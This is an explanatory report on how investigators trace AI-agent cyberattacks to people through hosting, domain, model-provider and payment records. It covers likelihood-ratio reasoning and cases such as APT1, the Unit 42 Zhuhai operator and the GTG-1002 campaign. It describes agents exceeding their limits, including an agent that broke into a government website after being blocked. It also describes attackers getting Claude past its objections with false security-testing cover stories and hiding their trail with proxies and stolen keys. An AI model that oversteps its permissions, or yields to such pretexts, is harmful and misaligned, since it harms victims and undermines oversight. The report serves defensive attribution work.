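# Account, infrastructure and payment records as evidence of a person behind an AI-run operation

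## What records connect an AI agent to a person

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and runs in a loop, so it can take many steps without a person approving each one. Companies use agents to write software and answer customers. Agents have also broken into computer systems, sometimes because a criminal directed them to and sometimes because they went beyond an ordinary task. After such an incident, the victim and the police want to know whether a person was behind it and, if so, who.

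An AI agent needs a model, a machine to run on, network addresses, accounts with other services, and money. The suppliers of these usually keep records of their customers, and much of the evidence comes from those records. A trail is a chain of records that leads from an act towards whoever set it up, paid for it or profited from it. Investigators hope the trail ends at a human principal, meaning a person, or people in an organisation, on whose behalf the agent acts and who could stop or redirect it.

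### What an agent depends on

In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the usual arrangement, in which a human sponsor supplies the agent's accounts, computing power and means of payment, and can end its work by shutting down the process or revoking its credentials. The running costs they list include model calls, paid tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and money wasted on failed attempts. Companies bill someone for most of these costs, and they know at least something about the payer.

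| What the agent needs | Record it leaves | Who holds the record | Usual route for an investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | Prompts, replies, times, the account to charge | The model provider (a company that runs a language model on its own machines and sells access to it); nobody, if the agent runs a downloaded model privately | Subpoena for account details, warrant for the text |
| A machine | Customer name, payments, logins, contents of the disk | The hosting company, or the owner of a hijacked computer | Legal demand to the company; the owner's consent or a warrant |
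| Network addresses and domain names | Connection logs, subscriber and registration details | The victim, the internet provider, the domain registrar | The victim volunteers its own logs; legal demand to the others |
| Accounts with other services | Sign-up details, login times and addresses | The service, for example an email company | Legal demand |
| Money | Card and bank records, cryptocurrency transfers, identity documents | Banks and crypto exchanges; anyone, for transfers on a public blockchain | Legal demand to the bank or exchange; the blockchain is open to all |

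The rules for obtaining a model provider's records vary by country and company. Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2025), for example, in force since 1 January 2026, the company gives US agencies information about an account holder in response to a subpoena (a legal demand for records), a court order or the equivalent, but discloses what the user wrote and what the model answered only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. Account information includes a name, an email address, payment details and transaction history, as OpenAI explains in its figures for July to December 2025. In those six months, it received 224 requests for account information and disclosed data in 146 cases, and it received 75 requests for content and disclosed data in 62. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 requests for account information and 146 for content in the first half of 2026.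 These totals cover government requests of every kind, so they show that agencies regularly request these records but not how often the records identify an agent's owner.

Payment records differ from the other records because one form of payment, cryptocurrency, requires no name. Banks ask for government identity documents and card networks ask businesses for legal registration, as *The Agent Economy* (2026) notes in arguing for giving agents blockchain accounts instead. A bank account behind an agent therefore points to somebody's documents, which may be genuine, forged or stolen. A cryptocurrency wallet does not by itself point to any documents, because controlling it requires only a secret key.

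### One incident, from server log to name

In a hypothetical case, a company that sells machine parts discovers on a Monday that somebody copied its customer database over the weekend. Its server log contains several thousand requests within ninety minutes, all from one network address. The police look up the address in a public register and find that it belongs to a hosting company.

The trail could have ended at the parts company if the company had kept no logs or the intruder had deleted them. It could also have led to the wrong person, because an attacker can route traffic through a computer without its owner's knowledge. Lin's 2016 essay for the Hoover Institution, *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, describes such a case, in which an attack on a US military computer seems to come from an 84-year-old woman in Arkansas while the attacker is in Greece.

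In the parts company's case, the police are lucky again when they subpoena the hosting company and receive a customer name, M. Keller, with an email address, card details and a list of logins. Lin points out that internet providers cannot always tell which customer was connected, because they may keep IP address records only briefly or share one address among many customers. If the hosting company is abroad, the police may need help from that country's authorities. The customer may also have given false details, although Lin notes that a repeated misspelling in them can be a clue.

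With a warrant, the police copy the disk of Keller's rented server. They find the agent's program and an API key, a secret string that lets software use a paid service and identifies the account to charge. The key matters because a model provider may be unable to trace an incident to an account. OpenAI wants government requests to identify the account unambiguously, and it warns civil litigants that it may be unable to find an account from a name, an IP address, a physical address or a phone number alone. In October 2025, Stanford's Center for Internet and Society asked whether OpenAI had the means to search by the text of a prompt if a warrant named no account (Stanford CIS, 2025).

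Keller might have wiped the server, leaving no key. Or the disk might hold an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately, so no provider would have a log. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to link what victims see to what model providers log, but it excludes privately run models because no provider logs their use.

In this example the key works, and the police ask the provider to preserve the account's data while they apply for a warrant. Under US law such a request covers 90 days. OpenAI will extend it for another 90, and Anthropic describes the same first step. Evidence can be lost if the police delay the request. According to Tom's Guide's *20 million ChatGPT logs are to be shown in court*, OpenAI removes deleted and temporary ChatGPT chats after 30 days. A court order had required the company to keep consumer ChatGPT and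 API content indefinitely, but OpenAI (2025) reports that this requirement ended on 26 September 2025.

The provider's records also name Keller and list the same card, and the bank confirms who Keller is. If somebody had stolen the key, the records would have named the victim of the theft. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reported that in October 2026 researchers at the security company Symantec described an agent that searches for exposed AI services and runs on other people's model access, leaving the victims to pay for it.

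Even when all the records agree, they establish only who holds the accounts. Another person may have used Keller's login. Lin compares this to a road death, where knowing who owned the car does not settle who was driving.

### Four explanations for the same account

Suppose nobody stole anything, and Keller did rent the server and pay for the model. What happened that weekend is still open.

In a directed operation, a person chooses the targets and steers the agent as it works. Keller may have done this by picking the parts company and telling the agent what to try next. In a launched operation, a person sets the agent going with a harmful aim and then leaves it to work. Keller may instead have told the agent to find and copy customer databases, then left it running and never heard of the parts company. The Symantec case fits the description of a launched operation, since the agent's instructions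 allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval.

Keller may also be a competitor who asked for a price comparison, and the agent got around a login page to complete it. In an unintended operation like this, the agent has an identifiable owner, but nobody asked for the harmful act. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* describes a real example, in which an OpenAI agent researching public healthcare spending broke into an Australian government website after being blocked.

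An ownerless operation is one in which no person now controls, funds or profits from the agent. Even an operation like this can have an account in a real person's name. The agent may have stolen a key from Keller, who pays the bill without knowing it and so isn't funding the agent in any useful sense. Or Keller may have started the agent long ago and abandoned it, leaving it to run on leftover prepaid credit. In either case, the police could trace the account to Keller but would not find anyone running the agent.

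Three questions need separate answers: who holds the account, who started the operation, and who chose what it did. Except in the theft and abandonment cases, Keller holds the account and started the operation, whether it was directed, launched or unintended. Keller chose to attack the parts company only if the operation was directed. The name, card and email address are the same in every case. Most of the evidence that could distinguish the cases is in the prompts, which investigators need a warrant to obtain, and in the times when somebody logged in to give instructions.

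Even the prompts may not show whether a person directed a particular action. Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, told Live Science that people set the goals and supply the means while agents decide how to reach those goals. He said outsiders find it hard to tell an agent's interpretation of an instruction from autonomy. *SARC* (2026), a design for governing agents, proposes that systems separately record who requested an action, which agent planned it, which agent carried it out and under whose authority. "An agent acting on behalf of a user is not the user," the paper states. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction for lawyers between which legal person an agent acts for and whether that person had authority for the act.

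Knowing who ran an AI agent may not be enough for a criminal case. When AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their own models had broken into other organisations, there was no need to trace the account holder. Yet some legal experts told the Los Angeles Times that a criminal case would face an extremely high burden, because there was no evidence that anyone had designed the models to hack into other networks (*AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?*, 2026).

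### What it means to find nobody

If the search finds only a blank server, a false name and a card belonging to someone in another country, does that suggest the agent has no owner?

Forensic scientists weigh this kind of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024), a paper on recognising authors by their writing, gives the rule:

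posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

In an invented example with simple numbers, a person is behind 1,000 of 1,010 incidents and the other 10 are ownerless, so the prior odds of "ownerless" are 1 to 100. Investigators find no name in 9 of the 10 ownerless incidents (in the tenth they find the victim of a stolen key). They also find no name in 600 of the other 1,000, because careful criminals leave none. A failed search is therefore 90% probable if the agent is ownerless and 60% probable if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, which makes the posterior odds 1.5 to 100. Finding no name raises the chance that an incident is ownerless from about 1% to about 1.5%.

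The result depends on how good the search was. If investigators missed the person in only 50 of the 1,000 incidents, the ratio would be 18 and the chance about 15%. Failing to find a person is therefore stronger evidence when the police obtained the disk, the provider's logs and the payment records. If the hosting company had deleted its records before anyone asked for them, the search would have failed whoever ran the agent, so the failure is almost no evidence either way.

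Suppose that, of the 1,000 incidents with a person behind them, 500 are directed, 300 launched and 200 unintended, and that the search fails in 350, 210 and 40 of them respectively. Unintended operations are 20% of the incidents but under 7% of the 600 failures, since an honest owner rarely rents a server under a false name. On these figures, a missing name is better evidence against an accident than for an ownerless agent. But the assumption about honest owners could be too generous. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that everyone who uses agents risks liability and so has some reason to want the agents' acts to be hard to trace.

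The result in this example depends mostly on the prior odds. If "ownerless" and "a person" began at equal odds, the same failed search would give a 60% chance that the agent had no owner. *ARCANE* (2026), a method for recognising the same attacker across several campaigns, begins by treating every known actor as equally likely, which is reasonable when nothing favours one suspect over another. Little supports equal odds here. Qu and colleagues regard self-sustaining agents as a near-term possibility, but in April 2026 they wrote of "the current absence of fully self-sovereign agents". Their definition is stricter than "ownerless" because it also requires an agent that can copy itself and adapt, so their remark does not establish the 1 in 100 figure.

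Lund and Iyer (2017), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argue in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* that an expert who gives someone else a likelihood ratio should also describe its uncertainty. The 60% above is a guess, and a reader who instead thinks that 90% of the people behind such operations escape identification will get a ratio of 1.

### Where the evidence comes from

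Evidence about these records comes from four kinds of work, which support different conclusions. Case reports describe real incidents, but only those that someone noticed and chose to publish, and they often have large gaps. For example, Symantec's decoy service recorded more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, the company's report does not give the number of attackers or successful compromises.

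In a controlled experiment, Chocron and colleagues measured how often a method traces agents to the right account. They ran the agents themselves, so they knew the correct answers. They also assumed that the model provider keeps logs and answers requests honestly, so their results may not hold if the provider is uncooperative.

Qu and colleagues cite a developer's post about an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. If the post is accurate, it shows that an agent can bring in money at least once. It doesn't establish whether the $200 covered the cost of running the agent, or whether the agent could have continued without its developer.

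In a theoretical analysis, Qu and colleagues derive that an AI agent can do without a sponsor only if its expected income at least equals its running costs. Investigators can use this condition to decide what to look for, starting with where the agent's income arrives and who pays its server bill.

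## Domain registrations, rented servers and command-and-control links

Anyone who runs an agent in secret still needs a server, and often a domain name and an email address. Customers can sign up under false names, but they have less control over what the supplier records for itself, such as the network address they connected from.

### What the companies record

Customers rent a domain name, such as example.com, from a company called a registrar. The registrar asks for a name, postal address, email address and phone number, and it has records of how the customer paid and which other domains are in the same account. Until May 2018, anyone could look up most of the contact details in a public directory called WHOIS. When the EU's data protection regulation took effect that month, ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, let registrars hide personal details. In January 2025, a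 new directory replaced WHOIS for endings such as .com. It usually shows the registrar, the registration and expiry dates and the registrant's country, but not the registrant's name or email address. Some customers also pay a proxy service to register the domain in the service's name.

A hosting company records the customer's name, payments and logins, as well as which network address each server had and when. The dates matter because the company may give the same address to a different customer a month later. If the customer went through a reseller, the hosting company may know only the reseller, and it will have no card number for a server bought with bitcoin.

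An email provider typically has a customer's recovery address, phone number and the network addresses used at sign-up and at later logins. The phone number is often more useful than the name, because a customer can make up a name but needs a working number to receive the code that completes the sign-up.

These records still exist when the public cannot see them. Commercial firms sell old copies of WHOIS, and police can legally demand records. As with a model provider, US police need a subpoena for an email or hosting customer's account details and a warrant for the messages. An intermediate type of court order covers other records, such as whom the account wrote to. Since August 2026, the EU's e-evidence regulation has let authorities in one member state send orders directly to hosting companies, registrars and proxy services in another. The company normally has ten days to answer, or eight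 hours in an emergency.

### Two people identified before AI agents

The security company Mandiant published *APT1* in February 2013. The report attributed intrusions at 141 organisations to a group in Shanghai, which Mandiant believed was Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. It describes several of the hackers by their online names, including UglyGorilla.

One email address connected UglyGorilla's accounts to the domain hugesoft.org. In January 2004, someone using that name asked a question on a Chinese military website, and the user profile listed the email address and gave "JackWang" as the user's real name. In October 2004, someone used the same email address to register hugesoft.org, which became part of the group's infrastructure. In 2011, hackers leaked the user list of rootkit.com, a site about software that hides on computers. The list included an UglyGorilla account with the same email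 address, created from a network address in a Shanghai range that Mandiant had already connected to the group.

None of these records would have been much use alone. The forum profile only showed that somebody was interested in cyber warfare, the domain registration details could have been invented, and plenty of innocent people used rootkit.com. The email address they shared made it likely that one person was behind all three.

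Mandiant observed another hacker, DOTA, creating a Gmail account and giving Google a Shanghai mobile number to receive the verification code. The number probably worked, but Mandiant's report gives no real name for DOTA. To link a phone number to a name, an investigator needs the phone company's records or another account with the same number, and Mandiant, as a private American company, could not demand records from a Chinese phone company.

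In May 2014, US prosecutors charged five officers of Unit 61398, including Wang Dong, whom they identified as UglyGorilla. The case has not gone to trial, so no court has tested the identification.

The FBI could demand records that Mandiant could not. Its complaint against the North Korean programmer Park Jin Hyok, made public in September 2018, covers the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 and the WannaCry ransomware of 2017. The FBI used about 100 search warrants for about 1,000 email and social media accounts, and made about 85 formal requests to other countries.

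These records connected two groups of accounts. The attackers had used one group, in the name of Kim Hyon Woo, which the FBI considered a probable alias. The other belonged to people at Chosun Expo, a company that the FBI describes as a front for the North Korean government. Park had worked for the company in China, programming for paying clients. The Chosun Expo accounts had Kim Hyon Woo's addresses in their address books, both groups had access to the same encrypted archive, and logins to both came from the same network addresses. Park's name came from the Chosun Expo accounts, where he had used it for ordinary programming work.

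Both cases support the idea that investigators identify people through reuse rather than from any single record, but reuse alone was not enough. Without an account containing a real name, investigators would only have linked one alias to another. In each case the name was in an account made for something other than hacking, where the person had less reason to hide. Reuse can also connect an account to a team rather than to one person. The complaint accuses Park of belonging to a conspiracy and does not claim that he personally carried out every step.

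An agent could make this kind of search harder. People reuse an email address because opening a new one is a nuisance, but software can open one for every service. According to Mandiant (2026), attackers already use "automated registration pipelines" to obtain premium accounts on AI platforms, and they pool accounts behind relay servers. The changes to WHOIS also make the search harder, because anyone repeating Mandiant's search with a newly registered domain would probably find the email address hidden and need a legal demand or the registrar's cooperation to get it.

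### What a command-and-control link shows

A command-and-control server, or C2, is a machine that compromised computers contact to get instructions or deliver data. The malicious program on each computer usually sends the server a short message, called a beacon, at regular intervals.

If a victim's log contains a beacon to the same address every sixty seconds, with a valid reply each time, the replies show that a machine at that address was prepared to receive the beacons. Without replies, the log shows only that the malicious program contained the address. A machine that receives beacons may not belong to the attacker, because police and security companies sometimes take over command-and-control domains to find victims. Investigators therefore need to know who controlled the address on the day of the traffic.

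Investigators cannot tell from the beacon whether a person or a program reads the data it sends. Ordinary software can answer beacons with commands someone prepared weeks earlier, and an AI agent can read the stolen data and decide how to reply. Long gaps at night might come from a person sleeping or from a program that waits until morning.

Better evidence comes from the connections people make to manage a server. For *APT1*, Mandiant counted 1,905 remote-desktop logins to the group's servers over two years, from 832 network addresses, 817 of them in China. In 97% of the sessions, the keyboard was set to simplified Chinese. Some of the hackers also used these servers to log in to Facebook and Twitter, which China blocks, and Mandiant noted that such logins could reveal who they were.

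Before AI agents, people were the obvious explanation for evidence like this. A program can now produce most of it:

| Sign | Why it suggests a person | How a program could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator logins | Somebody is maintaining the server | An agent that has the password logs in, on a schedule if necessary |
| Prompts and instruction files | Somebody told the agent what to do | Another model writes them |
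| Personal traffic from the same address | Somebody uses the connection for their own accounts | Software browses and posts so that a fake account looks real |
| Comments in a particular language | The developer or operator reads that language | A model writes them in that language or copies them with the code |
| An account verified by phone | Somebody received the code | Sign-up software reads the code from a rented number |

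Fake personal traffic already exists. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a contractor's platform for running more than 100,000 social media accounts. Language models simulated ordinary scrolling and browsing on each new account before it began to post campaign messages. On another platform, Google's researchers found prompts for adding deliberate typing errors so that the text would not seem automated.

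The contractor had a reason to imitate people, because social media companies look for automated accounts. An attacker has less reason to fake personal browsing on a private server that nobody is supposed to inspect. Personal traffic there is still fairly strong evidence of a person, unless the attacker was trying to mislead investigators. Administrator logins are weaker evidence, since an agent may need to log in to do its work.

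The same Google research, published in November 2026, includes a server where the evidence is harder to interpret. It held a system called exploit_agent, which looked for flaws in web applications and attacked them "without a human in the loop", and a configuration file with comments in Russian. According to Help Net Security, one comment labelled the system's API keys "for auto-exploitation (exploit_agent pilot)". Such a label helps somebody who has several sets of keys and expects to manage them later. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* explains that the comments suggest a Russian speaker developed the system, operated it or did both. If one person sold the system to another, the Russian speaker might be the seller.

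Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* describes such systems as working "all without human involvement". The phrase refers to the steps between a software update and an attack, so somebody could still have obtained the keys, started the system and collected the stolen data.

### The operator in Zhuhai

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had an unusually complete view of one operation because its AI agent exposed it by mistake. The agent used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and took orders through the messaging app Telegram. In response to one order, it started a file server and shared the operator's entire home directory instead of a separate folder. The directory contained API keys, target lists, a command history and the agent's session logs. Andy Piazza, a research director at Unit 42, said his team could read the instructions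 the operator gave the models (IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*).

The operator used the aliases knaithe and KnYuan. Unit 42 assesses that this person is in Zhuhai, in southern China, citing activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the operator maintained 1DayNews, a tool that collects reports of new software flaws and sends alerts. As in the older cases, an important clue came from outside the attacks. Unit 42 does not publish the operator's legal name or explain which GitHub detail pointed to Zhuhai, so outsiders cannot check that inference.

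The operator had tried to avoid leaving a trail. Connections to two American AI tools went through another company's proxy, the operator had emptied some directories after use, and no chat logs from one of the tools remained on the server. But the connections to DeepSeek were direct, and OpenAI disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. The agent's mistake then exposed much of what was left on the server. A careful operator whose agent made no such mistake would be less likely to appear in a public report, so we can't tell from this case how often attackers leave this much evidence.

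The logs also give some evidence about who chose the targets. In a session on 7 May 2026, the agent received a task, gave up on one software product when its attempts failed, and compared ten product families before choosing another. A search found 25,209 Chinese systems running the second product. The agent sampled about 100 of them and broke into none. Unit 42 recovered no instructions from the operator after the first.

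*An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), a summary from UT Austin RSOC, a university security centre in Texas, goes further and states that the operator "had sent one instruction over Telegram and walked away". This may well be true, but the recovered logs cannot establish it. Somebody could have watched the session without typing anything, or sent messages that were not in the files Unit 42 obtained. With that reservation, the session looks like a launched operation.

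The same person also attacked systems by hand. Unit 42 attributes all the confirmed break-ins to this manual work, including data theft from three organisations and commands run on 11 other systems. The operator returned to a Malaysian government body over several days, taking more care each time. A victim who traced one of these attacks to the server and found an agent there might easily blame the agent. To avoid this, investigators have to match the time of each attack with either the agent's session logs or the operator's typed commands.

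### Six hours, one prompt and a set of instruction files

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (September 2026) describes a second operation, which Mandiant investigated in the spring of 2026. There is much less evidence about the person behind this one. An attacker broke into an organisation's cloud account and used an AI coding chatbot, one prompt and a set of instruction files to set up a group of agents there. The agents collected thousands of other parties' login credentials in under six hours. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) quotes Google's finding that the agents fixed problems and switched network addresses "without manual intervention".

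The addresses belonged to the organisation that the attacker had broken into. Anyone who traced the traffic and asked the hosting company who its customer was would have received the first victim's name. The attacker did not need to rent a server for this stage, so there may be no rental record.

Google's researchers described the attacker as "suspected financially motivated" but did not publish a name or an alias. Their chief analyst, John Hultquist, spoke of "criminals" in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. These descriptions imply people, but the published evidence for them is indirect. Somebody or something broke into the cloud account before the agents began work, and the agents followed existing instruction files, which ITPro reports served as playbooks for scanning and collecting credentials.

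IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* concludes that a person still wrote the prompt and the instructions, which is the most likely explanation. Google also said in the September report that it had "not yet observed" criminals using fully autonomous systems against real targets. But the instruction files could have come from a model or another criminal, in which case their wording would reveal little about whoever used them. Whoever supplied the prompt is a better lead, because the prompt started this operation. The chatbot's provider may know which account it came from.

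The prompt and files were meant for collecting other people's credentials, so the operation was more likely deliberate than unintended. They do not show how closely anyone followed the work. A person could have been watching the results, ready to stop the agents, without taking any manual steps during troubleshooting.

In the same report, Google described an exposed C2 server that hosted Recon, a system for automated reconnaissance and managing stolen credentials. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* treats this as a separate discovery. The server contained instruction files and a folder for an agent's memory. Soon after Google detected it, the exposed folder became a working control panel for more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and other secrets. A control panel makes most sense if a person will look at it, since an agent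 can manage the same data without one. But a coding agent could also have built the panel because somebody had asked for it weeks before.

### Identity checks for customers

The United States has no general rule requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. In January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed one for foreign customers in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). American companies that rent out computing infrastructure, and their foreign resellers, would have had to run customer identification programmes. The Bureau noted that other industries already use these "know your customer" (KYC) checks. The proposal would also have let the government restrict access for customers involved in malicious activity.

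The think tank ITIF agreed with the aim but argued that the plan would be ineffective, create privacy risks and make American cloud companies less competitive (ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024)). Public comments closed on 29 April 2024. The proposal rested on two presidential orders, according to Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of them, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The identity checks came from the other, which Trump had signed in January 2021, so the revocation did not remove their basis. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, in a database of AI policy, still listed the proposal as not enacted in a summary based on a March 2025 copy.

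Such a rule would help most when an attacker rents a server directly. The attacker would then need forged documents or somebody else's, not just a false name. Whether an agent could pass the checks by itself is a separate problem. In the six-hour case, the check would have verified the victim's identity, not the attacker's. The rule would also do little against the China-linked group that, as ITPro reports, ran its own model on compromised cloud machines.

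Domain holders face lighter checks in most of the world. ICANN requires registrars to confirm that a customer's email address or phone number works, but not that the name is real. Software can set up either one. The EU's NIS2 directive goes further by requiring registries and registrars to have procedures for verifying registration data and to answer justified requests for that data within 72 hours. Member states had until October 2024 to put this into national law, and many missed the deadline. China requires real identity documents for domains ending in .cn.

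Even the lighter check can help investigators. UglyGorilla's email address could have passed it without revealing a name, but that address connected the domain to the other accounts.

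## Model-provider accounts, API keys and cloud bills

A hosting company can often tell investigators who rented a server, but not what anyone told the agent on it to do. If the agent uses a hosted model, the model provider may know both.

Besides account and payment details, a provider may have the network addresses the customer connected from and, for a limited time, the text of every request and reply. An agent sends a new request at almost every step, usually with the result of the previous step, so the saved text can include the names of files it opened and the error messages it received.

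The provider sees only what reaches its service. In the arrangement Chocron and colleagues describe, it doesn't see the agent's tools or machine, and an operator can use software to rewrite text before it reaches the provider. If the model writes a command to copy a database and the provider receives no further request, it cannot tell whether the command ran.

### How a person shows up in the log

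Suppose the police in the machine-parts case read the log for Keller's account. In this invented example, it has 4,000 requests from those ninety minutes. In 3,988 of them, the new text was something a program had returned, such as a list of files or a web page. The other 12 contain short instructions, which could be orders from a person.

The first appearance of the target's name helps show where the choice of target came from. If an instruction names the parts company before the agent has come across it, the choice came from outside the session. If the name first appears in a search result and the agent picks it from a list, Keller may never have heard of the company.

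Approvals are weaker evidence of a person because a script can send them too. For example, the agent might report a flaw, ask whether to use it, and receive "go ahead" seven minutes later. The timing of replies can help distinguish the two, since a simple script answers immediately or after a fixed delay, while a person tends to take longer over a longer report.

Corrections are more convincing evidence of a person, especially if they contain something the agent had no way of knowing. An instruction like "Skip the Leeds office, they changed their passwords on Friday" suggests somebody with another source of information. Pauses help only if the agent was waiting for an answer, since a schedule can also produce quiet nights, as it can in beacon traffic.

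A second model supervising the first could write all 12 instructions. The police would then need that model's log, or the file containing its orders, to find out who set it up.

Somebody may have been in charge of an agent even if the log has no typed instructions. One sentence is enough to launch an agent, and that sentence may be in a file the agent reads at the start of each session. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes propaganda operators who kept their standing instructions in such files and reused them almost word for word across hundreds of sessions.

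### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. It spent ten days tracing the activity and banning accounts. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, describes an operation against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins and attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002.

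The attackers built a program that split each intrusion into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave the jobs to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the attackers claimed to work for security companies that were testing defences. The program tracked progress and moved the work from one phase to the next, so software probably sent many of the messages in the log.

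Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People still stepped in at several stages, and the report gives timings for two examples:

| Stage | Claude's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Very little | Entered the target |
| Breaking in | Found a flaw, wrote an attack and, once approved, used it (1–4 hours in the example) | Read the findings and approved the attack (2–10 minutes) |
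| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and certificates and tested where they worked | Reviewed them and authorised access to particularly sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched a database and sorted the contents by intelligence value (2–6 hours) | Approved what to take (5–20 minutes) |
| Handing over | Wrote up the whole attack | Apparently passed continuing access to other teams |

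In a shorter summary, Anthropic puts the number of critical human decisions at perhaps four to six per campaign.

The company based its estimate on the tempo of the operation, the number of requests and patterns of activity, but it did not publish a calculation. The result depends heavily on what is counted. In the break-in example, people account for between 1% of the time (two minutes against four hours) and 14% (ten minutes against one hour). People's share is much larger if the measure is decisions about whom to attack and whether to proceed.

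The 80 to 90% figure also excludes building the program. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said people built the program and that this was the hardest part. He also said that Claude returned its list of a target's systems and did not begin testing them until a person had reviewed the list. He thought the work would have taken a team of about ten people without AI.

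Anthropic treats the speed of the requests as proof that the model was working autonomously. It first gave the peak rate as thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Even the corrected rate is too fast for a person to type, so software must have sent the requests. But a person can start thousands of requests with one click, and the rate doesn't help identify that person.

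Claude did most of the work in GTG-1002, but people chose the targets and approved the most important steps, so it was a directed operation. Anthropic could establish this because it had the log. A victim with only its own server records would have seen fast, automated traffic and might reasonably have concluded that nobody was directing it.

### The case for naming China

The report does not explain why Anthropic blames the Chinese state, but Klein gave CyberScoop several reasons. The infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and the targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. Activity in the usage logs fell mostly between 9am and 6pm, with none at weekends and apparently none on a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence he could not disclose.

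The working hours are stronger evidence that people were involved than that a government was. An agent can run through weekends, so if its logged activity stops when one country's offices close, that suggests it was waiting for employees. Those employees might work for a private contractor that keeps the same hours as a ministry. The overlap in infrastructure is more specific evidence, but outsiders cannot check it without the addresses.

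MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of cyberattacks, more cautiously describes GTG-1002 as a "likely China nexus" actor. China's foreign ministry said Anthropic had made accusations without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use an American model whose developer could detect the attack. She suggested that the attackers wanted publicity. They may instead have wanted a capable model and expected their cover story to last longer.

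Security companies usually publish indicators of compromise with a report like Anthropic's. These are network addresses, domain names and file fingerprints that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Anthropic published none, and the British researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained nothing defenders could act on. The Stack quoted a security specialist known as djnn, who pointed out that the report also did not name the attackers' tools. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence.

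Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Those organisations could check their systems for those indicators, but everyone else had to trust Anthropic.

Publishing the indicators would have helped outsiders test the attribution to China, but they would also need the prompts and the times they were sent to work out how much people did. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote that nobody knew "how often humans had to intervene". Anthropic's September 2026 report includes network addresses and domains for several other cases and, according to the Florida radio station WDBO, snippets of prompts and malicious code.

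### Extortion in 2025 and the breach in Mexico

Three months before the GTG-1002 report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described an extortion operation that used Claude Code. The criminal stole data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and threatened to publish it. Some demands exceeded $500,000. According to Anthropic, Claude helped decide which data to take, worked out how much each victim could pay and wrote the ransom notes.

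That case sounds more autonomous than GTG-1002, where people approved what to take. Yet Anthropic contrasts them the other way, saying that people were still very much directing the earlier operation. Both descriptions can be right, because the criminal could give instructions all day and still accept the price the model suggested. Investigators therefore learn more from a log by asking who made each decision than by asking how autonomous the operation was.

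Chocron and colleagues note that in the Mexican case a lone operator used Claude Code together with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several government bodies. The Israeli company Gambit Security recovered the attacker's conversations with Claude and reported the breach in February 2026. The attacker wrote in Spanish and claimed to be looking for flaws as part of a bug bounty programme. Claude objected at first. Gambit counted more than 1,000 prompts and more than 5,000 commands that the agent ran, or about five commands per prompt. Someone who prompts that often is probably watching closely, so this also looks like a directed operation, and a more hands-on one than GTG-1002.

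Gambit did not publish a name. The attacker used two model providers, so each had only part of the record. An investigator who approached only Anthropic would have missed whatever the attacker asked GPT-4.1 to do with the stolen data.

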